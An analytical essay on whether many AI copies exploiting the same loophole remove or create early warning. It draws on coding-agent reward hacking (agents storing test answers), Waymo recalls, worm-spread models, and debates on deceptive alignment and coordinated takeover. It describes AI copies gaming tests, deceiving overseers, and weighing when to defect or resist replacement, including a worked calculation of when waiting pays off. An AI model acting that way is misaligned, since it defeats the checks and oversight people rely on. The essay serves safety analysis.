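# Whether simultaneous exploitation by many AI copies removes or creates early warning

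## The question, and what counts as early warning

Simultaneous exploitation occurs when many running copies of one AI model use the same loophole before people can respond. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this removes or creates early warning. Some expect it to remove the small early failures from which people learn to fix a system. Others expect it to make misbehaviour easier to see, because thousands of copies doing the same odd thing stand out where a single copy would not.

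Suppose a coding model runs as a million copies, each working for a different customer. A hospital asks one copy for a program that decides which old patient records to erase, and supplies fifty sample records with the right answers as a test. The copy can't get the erasure rules working, so it stores the fifty answers in a list and has the program look them up. The program passes every test, but when it gets a record that isn't in the list, it answers "erase". Meanwhile, other copies are writing programs for other customers that must pass the same kind of test.

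An agent used this trick in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents (AI models that write, run and revise code over many steps) thirty large programming tasks. The agent's "compiler", which was supposed to translate any source code into something a machine can run, was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

### Copies, proxies and exploits

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. The fleet is all the copies of that model running at a given time, wherever they are deployed. Copies share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in remarks reproduced on Simon Willison's blog that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file and that the file never changes.

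Each copy receives its own customer's instructions and files, plus any notes that customer's product keeps from earlier sessions. Copies also differ in their permissions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lets operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) widen or narrow the model's default behaviour within limits. One copy may only suggest code to a programmer while another, with identical weights, installs code on a live server.

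Shared weights give every copy the same tendencies, but copies don't do the same thing every time, since models usually choose their words partly at random. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs.

Anthropic also says in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people send it similar messages. If a copy has a one in ten thousand chance of storing test answers when it faces a hard test, a million copies facing one such test each will produce about a hundred cases without communicating with each other.

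The hospital's fifty records are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers rely on such proxies because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, coding agents now write more than anyone can review. An exploit is a way of scoring well on a proxy, or getting past a rule, that defeats its purpose. In machine learning, exploiting a proxy is usually called reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, counted any way of passing a coding task's tests without solving the task as a hack, including writing the test answers into the program.

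Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between proxy and purpose with two sets of tests. The agent could see and rerun the first set, which checked features one at a time. It never saw the second, which combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests tried joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might demand both in one query. The measure is a subtraction:

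gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, almost regardless of which model they used. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines. This measure can overcount exploitation, because poor programming can produce the same gap as a deliberate trick, and weaker models had larger gaps. But the visible score was about the same in either case.

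An exploit of the proxy can't be detected from the proxy alone, so early warning requires a separate check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) counted a hack as confirmed only if the code contained a known trick, passed the ordinary evaluator and failed a stricter one that was immune to the trick. Most customers have only the ordinary evaluator, so they could not confirm a hack this way.

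### The patch cycle, and two views of what copies do to it

People usually fix such flaws after one causes a failure and someone reports it. A hospital clerk notices that the new program has marked a current patient's file for erasure. She reports it, and the supplier finds the stored answers in the code and adds hidden records to the test. If the model's developer hears of it, it can change the instructions that copies receive, add a filter or retrain the model. Anthropic similarly says that its more specific guidelines for Claude typically reflect "lessons learned" and may cover particular jailbreak patterns (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

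The cycle depends on a small-scale phase, the period in which an exploit causes only a few limited failures. One wrongly marked file does little harm, and the supplier can learn nearly everything it needs to know from it. Running many copies changes both how errors spread and how they can be fixed. Anthropic warns that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and become harder to correct. But a patch to the shared weights reaches every copy the developer serves, while no firm can correct a million human employees at once.

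Those who expect warning to disappear would argue that people make technology safe by letting it fail in small ways first, and that small failures come first only when systems fail separately. They would say AI copies do not fail separately, because once one copy finds an exploit, the rest can soon have it too, either because they have the same tendencies or because they read each other's work. Hu and colleagues observed hacks passing between coding agents through code and shared memory. By the time the clerk's report arrives, a thousand other hospitals have the same program, so on this view the first failure anyone notices may already be the large one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call this kind of fault a common shock, which strikes every agent built on a model at once and which adding more agents does not dilute. The *International AI Safety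 Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about whole economies, where a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an early account of catastrophe caused by many automated systems failing together.

The reply is that copies acting together are easier to detect. One copy in a million that stores test answers is almost impossible to find, and its output may look like an ordinary bug. When fifty thousand copies start doing it in one afternoon, the totals shift, and the developer can see the change because the copies run on servers whose records it can pool. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions "that individual conversations may not reveal". Correlated behaviour, in which copies do the same thing more often than independent systems would, is therefore both a hazard and a warning sign. *Why Better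 Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that AI agents in financial markets failed in synchrony, and called for audits of correlation across whole populations of models, alongside tests of each model alone. Holders of this view would add that a human organisation with fifty thousand staff taking the same shortcut has no comparable record of what each of them did.

Both sides can accept that copies of an AI behave alike, but they disagree about what this means for early warning. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "warning", since exploitation by many copies can be easy to notice but still be noticed late. An incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents is a real case for testing the two arguments, but only once it is clear what kind of warning each side means.

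### Alarm, early warning and warning shot

An alarm is any signal that something is wrong, whether or not there is still time to act. The clerk's report and a jump on a developer's chart are both alarms. The argument that correlated behaviour is easy to notice is mainly about alarms.

A warning shot is a failure that does limited harm and shows people that a larger one is possible. It can help them prepare for the next failure. If a faulty program erases one hospital's records, the warning comes too late for that hospital, but others may change how they test software. An AI warning shot is an accident or an act of misbehaviour that turned out smaller than it might have been, not a deliberate signal as the military phrase suggests.

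Some writers define "warning shot" much more strictly than others, and their forecasts differ accordingly. In the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one participant considered a definition that requires half of current sceptics to change their minds. By that standard, he thought, COVID-19 would not count as a warning shot for pandemics that threaten human survival. Under a more ordinary definition, he expected plenty of warning shots, such as AI employees embezzling funds. *Preparing for a warning shot* does not call warning shots likely, but finds it increasingly plausible that "partial or ambiguous signals" will come before a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, treats their arrival as hard to predict but is more confident that people are unprepared to make full use of them. That concern applies even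 to conspicuous failures, since a warning shot works only through what people do afterwards.

Early warning is stricter than either, because the alarm must leave enough time to prevent the harm it points to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control of AI refers to a warning shot in its title, but it is concerned with early warning in this sense. The institute proposes a framework with five severity levels to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene before the risk escalates.

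Two lengths of time decide whether an alarm is early. The warning window runs from the first detected sign to the point at which serious harm can no longer be prevented or undone. The response time is what people need to interpret the alarm, decide what to do, and stop or repair the copies. Early warning exists only if

warning window > response time.

Nagaraj and Lee make a similar comparison in their model of financial risk, where they count containment only if it takes effect within the window in which the harm occurs. For irreversible harm, they prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention, assuming that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. Under that assumption, an alarm set off by the act itself leaves no time to prevent the harm. An alarm set off by earlier, harmless uses of the same exploit could leave time, and whether such uses occur is part of what the two sides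 dispute.

The hospital case shows how much the outcome depends on things other than the alarm. In both of the invented timelines below, a monitoring program reports at 09:00 on a Monday that 3,000 copies have stored test answers in the past hour, compared with the usual dozen or so. Some of those copies were writing programs to erase records. The staff are equally quick in both timelines. In the first, hospital employees install new programs on Wednesdays, while in the second, the copies have permission to install their own, and the backups are overwritten soon after the records are erased.

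| Time | Employees install the programs | Copies install the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Monday 10:30 | Staff are still reading the suspect code | The last backups of the erased records are gone |
| Monday 11:00 | Staff conclude that the exploit is real | Staff conclude that the exploit is real |
| Monday 14:00 | Managers decide to suspend the copies and their programs | Managers decide to suspend the copies and their programs |
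| Monday 15:00 | The suspension takes effect | The suspension takes effect |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Installation would have begun | Nothing is left to save |
| Warning window | 48 hours | 90 minutes |
| Response time | 6 hours | 6 hours |

If employees control installation, the alarm is an early warning, with 42 hours to spare. If the copies control it, the same alarm comes four and a half hours too late to save the records, though it may still serve as a warning shot for other hospitals. A faster monitor would barely help, because even an alarm at 08:00 would leave a window of only two and a half hours. Keeping the backups for a week would make the alarm an early warning in the second timeline too, without changing the monitor, the staff or the copies.

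## How an exploit reaches every copy, and how fast

How long a warning window lasts depends partly on how many copies have an exploit when the warning comes and how fast that number is growing. An exploit may be in the weights at release, arrive with a training update, or pass from copy to copy, or many copies may each find it independently. The same exploit can spread in several of these ways, and spreading can take anywhere from seconds to years.

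### Four routes

Suppose training has left a coding model inclined to store test answers whenever it fails the same test several times in a row. Every copy has this inclination as soon as a server loads the weights, so the exploit takes no time to spread between copies. A copy won't use it until it meets a test that it keeps failing, which takes time, so the exploit may be available to the whole fleet before any copy has used it.

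A training update can give this inclination to a fleet that lacked it. During training, copies attempt many tasks and a program scores the results. If a lookup table gets a high score, training adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. After enough rounds, the copies use the trick routinely, and the developer ships the new weights. The training may take days or weeks, during which customers see nothing. The rollout can be much quicker because it only replaces one file with another.

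Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in San Francisco, Phoenix and other US cities, run a shared driving program. Waymo reports safety faults in the program to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as recalls, even when the repair is only new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that arrived in an update. The program already had a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the program predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it wrongly treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

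Waymo's faulty release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, after nearly four weeks, and the first known case came on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such cases. The repair went out in steps over 12 days, from November 5 to November 17. A company that serves a language model from its own machines could probably switch every copy to a new version within hours, but many developers choose a slower, staged rollout that reaches a small share of users first and widens if nothing goes wrong.

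Copies can also pass an exploit to each other without any change to their weights. For example, one copy might discover that a testing tool accepts any output containing the word "passed" and write this down as a tip. Other copies may then find the tip in a direct message, a memory file, shared code or a tool library. Hu and colleagues observed reward hacks passing between coding agents in this way, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 had a message board.

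A direct message can take effect in seconds or minutes, as soon as the recipient reads it and acts on it. A note in a memory file has no effect until another session opens the file. A shared tool library can be the fastest way to reach a whole fleet, because one altered function reaches every copy that calls it. If each copy reloads the library at the start of a task, and tasks last about an hour, the exploit reaches the whole fleet in about an hour.

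Copies that exchange nothing may still find the same exploit. If each of the million copies in the earlier example faces one hard test a week and has a one in ten thousand chance of finding the exploit, they will produce about a hundred cases a week. The total grows nearly linearly because old cases don't cause new ones, and half the fleet would take more than a century to find the exploit. Independent rediscovery this slow can't produce simultaneous exploitation by itself, but it can start the other routes, because only one of those hundred copies has to leave a note in a shared memory. If the odds were one in ten, about a hundred thousand copies would find the exploit in the first week, which would hardly differ from what happens when the disposition is already in the weights.

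### Common and rare triggers

Copies with identical weights won't necessarily misbehave at the same time. A copy with a bad disposition behaves normally until it meets a trigger, the kind of input or situation that sets off the bad behaviour.

Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo put the number of affected cars at 1,212 and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Yet the collisions came about seven weeks apart on average, because the defect caused one only when a car met a barrier that its software handled badly. If all 1,212 cars had been running throughout, which overstates the fleet's size, each would have averaged one collision every 150 years, so someone testing a single car could easily have missed the fault.

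One failure can be enough to protect the rest of the fleet. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted the operation of all 3,791 of its cars at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This is close to an ideal patch cycle, and it worked partly because floods are local. A storm over every city at once could have put many cars in the same situation before anyone had studied the first failure.

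Freeway roadworks produced a less tidy pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five that did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. All 3,871 recalled cars had the fault, but only those that reached a confusing closure showed it. The incidents cluster by day and region, which suggests that several cars met the same local triggers in turn. Cones that mislead one car are likely to mislead the next car running the same program.

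Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on all the affected cars between June 16 and June 29, but similar failures returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9. Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury. The new recall covered 4,488 cars, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep them off freeways. So even when a shared fault produces small, scattered failures, people may fix the cases they have seen and leave related ones unfixed.

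A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how one event can trigger the same behavior in many copies at once. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's program treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". This created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area.

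Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution that had worked in smaller outages, but it became a problem because so many cars did it at once. Scattered examples would have given little warning, since each looked like a car being careful. This is a harder problem than a rare trigger, because the harm comes from many cars acting together and doesn't exist on a small scale.

Copies of a language model also face both common and rare triggers. A popular testing tool may release a faulty version that makes thousands of coding tasks fail on the same morning, or a developer may change the instructions that every copy receives. A rare trigger might be a damaged file in an unusual format. The Waymo cases show that one program can fail on separate occasions, as people who expect a small-scale phase assume. But these were driving errors. The cars didn't search for ways around a rule or hold back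 until a failure would do more damage, and an AI system that could do either might produce a different pattern.

### How long the first failure and the spread take

Let N be the number of copies and r the rate at which each copy fails. If the copies fail independently, the fleet as a whole fails at a rate of Nr, and the average time to the first failure is

1/(Nr).

Suppose each copy fails, on average, once in a hundred years of continuous running. With a thousand copies, the first failure comes after about five weeks on average. With a million copies, it comes after about 53 minutes. If people then need six hours to respond, as in the hospital example, the million copies will have about seven more failures before they do. A large fleet can therefore reveal a rare fault soon after release, while failures are still few, if someone notices the first one.

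That calculation depends on the failures being independent. The same million copies could average 10,000 failures a year by failing about 27 times a day, or by failing 10,000 times in one afternoon when a common trigger arrives. In the second case, there may be no earlier failure to learn from.

Spread by contact needs a different model, because each affected copy helps to produce the next ones. Researchers who study computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, borrowed one from epidemiology. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, give it as

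di/dt = βi(1 − i),

where i is the affected share of the population and β is the rate at which one carrier passes the infection on while almost everyone else is still unaffected. At first i is tiny, so the number of carriers grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/β units of time. Growth slows as carriers increasingly contact others that already have the infection. The result is an S-shaped curve, called logistic growth.

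Solving the equation shows that going from k affected copies to half the fleet takes about

log₂(N/k) doublings,

as long as k is a small part of N. Constant doubling would get there one doubling sooner, and the slowing near the middle of the curve accounts for the difference. For a fleet of 1,000,000 and a starting group of 100, which is the number that independent rediscovery gave above, the answer is about 13.3 doublings.

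How long that is depends on the doubling time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during its first minute. It gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm of 2001. The 12 hours in the table is an assumed value for tips passing between AI copies, chosen to show a slower spread.

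| Doubling time | From 100 copies to half of 1,000,000 | From 1% of the fleet to half |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 113 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 8.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 12 hours (assumed) | 6.6 days | 3.3 days |

The size of the fleet has little effect on how long an exploit takes to reach every copy. A fleet ten times as large needs only 3.3 more doublings, which take 28 seconds at Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Detecting the spread at 100 copies instead of at 10,000, which is 1% of the fleet, gains 6.6 doublings. That is more than three days if the doubling time is 12 hours, but less than a minute at Slammer's speed.

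The model can overestimate or underestimate how fast an exploit spreads among AI copies. In the model, a carrier stays a carrier, but an AI session ends and its contents may disappear. With a doubling time of 12 hours, a carrier passes the exploit on about once every 17 hours. If sessions last eight hours and leave nothing behind, each carrier passes it to less than half a new copy on average, and the exploit dies out. It can persist if sessions write to a memory that later ones load. The model also has carriers pass the exploit on one contact at a time, so it underestimates how fast an exploit spreads through a shared tool library that every copy reads.

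Chance in the first few contacts also greatly affects how fast a worm spreads. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and in 95% of runs it had infected 80% or less. They judged defences by the bad runs because a system designed for the average outcome would fail regularly.

### Slammer and automatic detection

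The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had been available since the previous year. Moore and colleagues found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and believed the true number was higher. The worm carried no code to destroy data, but its traffic overloaded networks, with effects including cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

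The worm spread fast because it was small and didn't wait for replies. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies as quickly as its connection allowed. Early on, each machine sent about 4,000 a second to random internet addresses. Roughly one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. With these figures, the growth equation gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured value. The spread slowed after a few minutes, mainly because the worm had clogged the networks.

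An AI copy can't pass on an exploit 4,000 times a second, because the recipient has to read the tip and decide to use it. But unlike Slammer, it doesn't have to guess addresses. A note on a shared board reaches every copy running the same weights, and those copies may be inclined to accept it. Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time is therefore best treated as evidence that an exploit can spread between identical programs faster than people can react, not as an estimate for language models.

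People responded to Slammer quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few critical services needed. Moore and colleagues concluded that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. A later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), called for techniques that detect and respond to worms automatically. It also warned that a worm that stopped sending after ten minutes might take hours or days to identify. Slammer was conspicuous because its careless design jammed networks, and a quieter worm would not have given that warning.

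*Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposes an automated system that is meant to raise the alarm sooner by monitoring unused internet addresses, which receive little legitimate traffic. If traffic to these addresses stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, a program estimates its growth rate and updates the estimate with each new reading. During a worm outbreak, the estimate settles at a steady positive value because each infected machine keeps infecting others at much the same rate, whereas random noise makes it jump about or settle near zero. Looking for this trend avoids many of the false alarms that a simple threshold would cause.

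In simulation, the method detected both Code Red and Slammer when they had infected only 1% to 2% of vulnerable machines. The simulated Code Red took 199 minutes to reach 1% and 223 minutes to reach 2%. Given its rate of growth, detection at that stage left people at least two hours to respond before it reached half. The simulated Slammer reached 1% after 45 seconds and infected most vulnerable machines within three minutes, which left no time for a person to respond.

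These results rest on some generous assumptions. Zou and colleagues had real background-traffic data for Code Red, from one network, but none for Slammer, so they reused the Code Red figures. The readings also have to come faster than the worm grows. The researchers took one reading a minute for Code Red and one a second for Slammer, and left open how to choose the interval for a new worm of unknown speed. A developer who totals suspicious behaviour once a day has the same problem. The daily report would track a spread that doubles every 12 hours reasonably well, but one that doubles every few minutes would be over before the next report.

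A worm can also skip the slow early phase. Zou and colleagues simulated one that started with a list of 1,000 vulnerable machines and infected them all before it sent anything to unused addresses. It reached 1% of the population in 45 minutes instead of 199. The method still detected the worm when it had infected 1% to 2% of the population, in part because the larger starting group made the signal clearer. An exploit that a training update gives to every copy is an extreme version of this case, since there is no gradual spread to detect.

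Detection also has to trigger a response that can stop the spread. Moore and colleagues compared blocking each infected machine with blocking the worm's code wherever it appears. To hold Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, a system that blocked machines had to react within 20 minutes, because new machines kept getting infected. A system that blocked the code had about two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to stop every later attempt. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes a second, the code-blocking system had only about two minutes. Slammer's speed was close to this, allowing for its smaller pool of vulnerable machines.

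Those figures assume that the defence covers the entire internet. When the 100 best-connected internet providers did the blocking, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even if they reacted in under a second, a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines in a day, because it kept spreading through the other 0.3%. A developer that runs every copy on its own servers can do better, since it can suspend them all. But some paths will stay open if customers run the model on their own machines, or keep the exploit in tools and memory files that the developer doesn't control.

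## The argument that copies acting together leave no small failures to learn from

Some of the best-known arguments that AI will fail without warning concern systems that, unlike the Waymo cars and the Slammer worm, could also plan to behave well until misbehaviour would succeed.

### Christiano's account of correlated automation failure

In his 2019 essay, Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems help run companies, law enforcement and armies. Developers find these systems by trying a huge number of behaviors in training and keeping whatever scores well. Some of the systems they keep may seek influence, because doing a job well is a good way to gain it. In a comment under the essay, Christiano gives the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that doing well in training will help it get them, and training would then select it.

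Christiano expects some failures along the way. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources and resist being shut down. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to say how large it was, and a remedy might be expensive. They might therefore put off a serious response until they had a clear warning shot. Yet if they are good at fixing small failures, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

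In the hospital example, the supplier might add more hidden tests each time a clerk reports a wrongly marked file, and no hospital would ever lose more than a few records. Patients would benefit, but no hospital board would see a reason to pay for keeping backups longer. If an exploit later got past the tests at a thousand hospitals, the backups would expire as quickly as before.

In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He thinks influence-seeking systems would then stop behaving as intended, because they would gain more by holding power after a collapse than by cooperating before it. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set this off. A few systems fail, and the growing disturbance exposes more systems to conditions unlike those of their training, where they fail too. Some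 systems therefore fail without any plan, while others turn against people because they no longer gain from behaving well.

Small failures do happen in Christiano's account, but it may lack mid-sized ones, large enough to change policy but small enough to survive. But in the comments he says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He adds that most plausible ways for an AI to tamper with the sensors people use to watch it would involve intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected that safeguard to fail eventually, but quite late.

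### Hubinger's argument that similar systems defect together

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has argued that similarity between AI systems makes a warning shot for deceptive alignment unlikely. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later.

Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to resemble each other closely. Training one costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train their own. Those that train their own will probably use a method that has already worked, since a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use one generation of AI to build the next, which tends to pass on the earlier generation's goals.

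He concludes that well-behaved and deceptive systems are unlikely to exist side by side. If the first advanced model is deceptive and its developer misses this in training, every copy is deceptive. The copies could then coordinate to turn against people at the same time, when the damage would be irreversible.

A lone deceptive system would have reasons to act quickly, because another AI with different goals might act first or the developer might be about to replace it. Copies that share goals would not be rivals in this way, and Hubinger thinks they would also have less to fear from a successor, which would probably share their goals too. Without pressure to act early, they would either all defect or all continue to behave well.

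### The speed version and the strategy version

Christiano and Hubinger both describe many systems failing together, but the claim that this leaves no early warning can rest on either of two sets of premises. In the speed version, copies exploit a flaw without any plan:

1. Many copies have the same exploit, or can soon get it.
2. Each copy uses the exploit as soon as it has an opportunity.
3. The exploit goes from first detected use to widespread use in less than the response time.
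4. Widespread use does serious harm that people can't undo.

In the strategy version, copies hold back until acting together would succeed:

1. The copies share a goal that people would stop them from pursuing.
2. The copies can judge that an attempt now would fail and that a later, joint attempt would succeed.
3. They can settle on a moment to act without people noticing.
4. No copy acts early in a way that people notice and understand.
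5. Once the copies act together, people can't recover.

The speed version depends on how quickly failures spread and people respond, and on how common the triggers are. If triggers are rare, scattered failures may still come first, as they did with Waymo's barrier collisions. The strategy version is harder to test because it predicts a long quiet period, which people would also see if the copies were safe.

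The two versions also call for different defences. If the copies have no plan, a developer that can suspend a fleet in ten minutes instead of six hours may turn a late alarm into an early one. Copies with a plan would wait until they could beat the faster response. That could delay an attempt, perhaps indefinitely, but would not produce an earlier alarm.

### Shah's five routes to a warning shot

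Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the argument with Hubinger online, listed five ways in which people might still get a warning shot for deception. He thought that similarity between systems makes only one of them less likely, exposure by another AI. Hubinger disagreed about some of the others and doubted that the rest would count as warning shots.

| Shah's route to a warning shot | Hubinger's answer |
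|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and this makes clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people | He is unsure how to treat this case, but it doesn't really demonstrate a deceptive model |
| A misaligned but incompetent system tries a deceptive plan, and people catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle |
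| A competent misaligned system faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail | Less likely, because the replacement would probably have similar goals |
| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | Similarity makes no real difference, but this isn't a warning shot if the model has done no harm |
| Another AI demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | No dispute, since Shah agrees that similarity makes this less likely |

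Hubinger's answer about replacement is stronger than his answer about bungling. Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability p, an attempt next year would succeed with probability q, and the chance that the system is still running next year is s. If a failed attempt ends everything and the system cares only about eventual success, it does better to wait whenever

s × q > p.

With p at 10%, q at 80% and s at 50%, waiting gives a 40% chance of success, so it is better than acting now. If the developer plans to retire the model next week, s might fall to 5%. Waiting then gives a 4% chance, and a desperate attempt makes sense. But if the successor is 90% likely to have the same goals, s is effectively 90%, and waiting gives a 72% chance. The pressure to act early disappears, as Hubinger says, provided that the model has good reason to expect its successor to share its goals.

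It is less clear that acting together makes a plan harder to bungle. A joint attempt is more powerful once it starts, but until then thousands of copies have to keep it secret, and any one of them might say something revealing to a customer.

Shah's more general objection was that Hubinger assumed a sudden jump in what the copies can do together. If their joint ability grows gradually, there should be a period when they are capable enough to attempt deception but not to get away with it. People would catch some of these attempts and learn from them. To skip that period, the copies would have to go almost directly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover. Shah thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single AI system applied equally to a group of systems.

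Shah also questioned the assumption that a system inclined to deceive must be good at hiding it. Hubinger replied that developers would presumably catch a clumsy deceiver during training and not release it. Shah thought that catching it in training would already be a warning shot.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Hubinger denied that he was relying on a jump. His argument required only that the copies could coordinate, because copies that can coordinate can also wait. Another participant in the discussion developed this reply by separating three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed now. All three could improve smoothly, but if deception and self-assessment come first, systems will know that they are too weak to win and will hide this. Their first takeover attempt would then be one that succeeds.

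The same commenter compared this to a mutiny. Sailors considering mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may see no failed mutinies before the real one. This doesn't require a sudden change in the crew, since discontent can spread one sailor at a time.

Shah accepted the point for takeovers but thought it left out most of what he meant by a warning shot. Systems could deceive people about smaller things, such as by tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money and then spending it on something else. People constantly deceive each other without being confident that they could take over the world, and Shah saw no reason to expect AI systems to be different.

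The commenter answered that such a theft would soon be discovered. The chief executive would try to recover the money and would shut the system down, so a system with long-term plans would have a reason not to steal. The commenter allowed that a system might still steal if it wanted something it could get before anyone noticed, or if it could use the money to put a copy of itself out of reach.

The order in which the skills arrive therefore matters a lot, and nobody can settle it by argument alone. Judging whether a takeover would succeed is hard because it requires predicting how governments, companies and other AI systems would react to something that has never happened. Hiding a small theft is much easier, so a model could become good at it long before it could judge its chances in a takeover. It would then be more likely to make an overconfident attempt that people could learn from. The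 reply to Shah shows that a silent run-up is possible without a jump, but not that it is likely.

### Must the copies share goals?

Shah doubted that similar systems would have similar goals. He expected developers to use much the same algorithms but to fine-tune their systems (train them further on narrower material) for very different tasks, and he thought alignment depends heavily on that later training. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

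This dispute matters less for a fleet, whose copies all have the same weights. Even so, identical copies may have different goals. If each copy's goal is to continue its own session, two copies competing for one server are rivals. Shah pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Hubinger granted that AI systems would have some such self-centred preferences, but he still expected copies to cooperate.

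The exploits that researchers have measured in coding agents are little evidence that copies work toward a shared goal. A copy that stores test answers does so to pass its own test, and its high score doesn't help any other copy. It also gains nothing by waiting, since it is being tested now. The strategy version of the argument holds only if copies care about something beyond their current task, such as how the world turns out or what future versions of the model will be like. Many copies can cheat in the same way without caring about anything beyond the task.

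### Can the copies agree on a moment?

Unlike human conspirators, who can meet and set a date, copies of a model may have no private channel for agreeing on one. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes AI systems that coordinate a takeover from systems that each seek power within a short period without coordinating. The essay considers it highly unlikely that the uncoordinated systems would all choose the exact same moment by chance. But a takeover might not need such precision if people take days to deal with each attempt.

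The essay describes two things that could cause separate attempts to happen at nearly the same time. One is a crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, which makes success more likely for every system at once. Christiano's cascade also begins this way. The other is a visible first attempt, which other systems might join because they hope for a share of the result or because they expect people to tighten security after catching the first. Cutting off communication between systems would prevent coordination in advance but would not remove either trigger.

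However, a visible first attempt also alerts people. The essay compares two escapes by AI systems in different countries. People may have fully recovered from the first before the second begins if the escapes are six months apart, but may still be dealing with the first if they are a few days apart. So even when one copy's move sets off the rest, early warning depends on the gap between the first move and the others, and on how quickly people respond.

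*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warned of simultaneous failures, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found them in financial agents. These failures suggest that systems can act alike without exchanging messages. Systems can fail in the same way without knowing that the others exist, but to hold back together, each copy would have to predict what the others will do and rely on that prediction, which is much harder. Evidence of shared failures therefore supports the speed version more than the strategy version.

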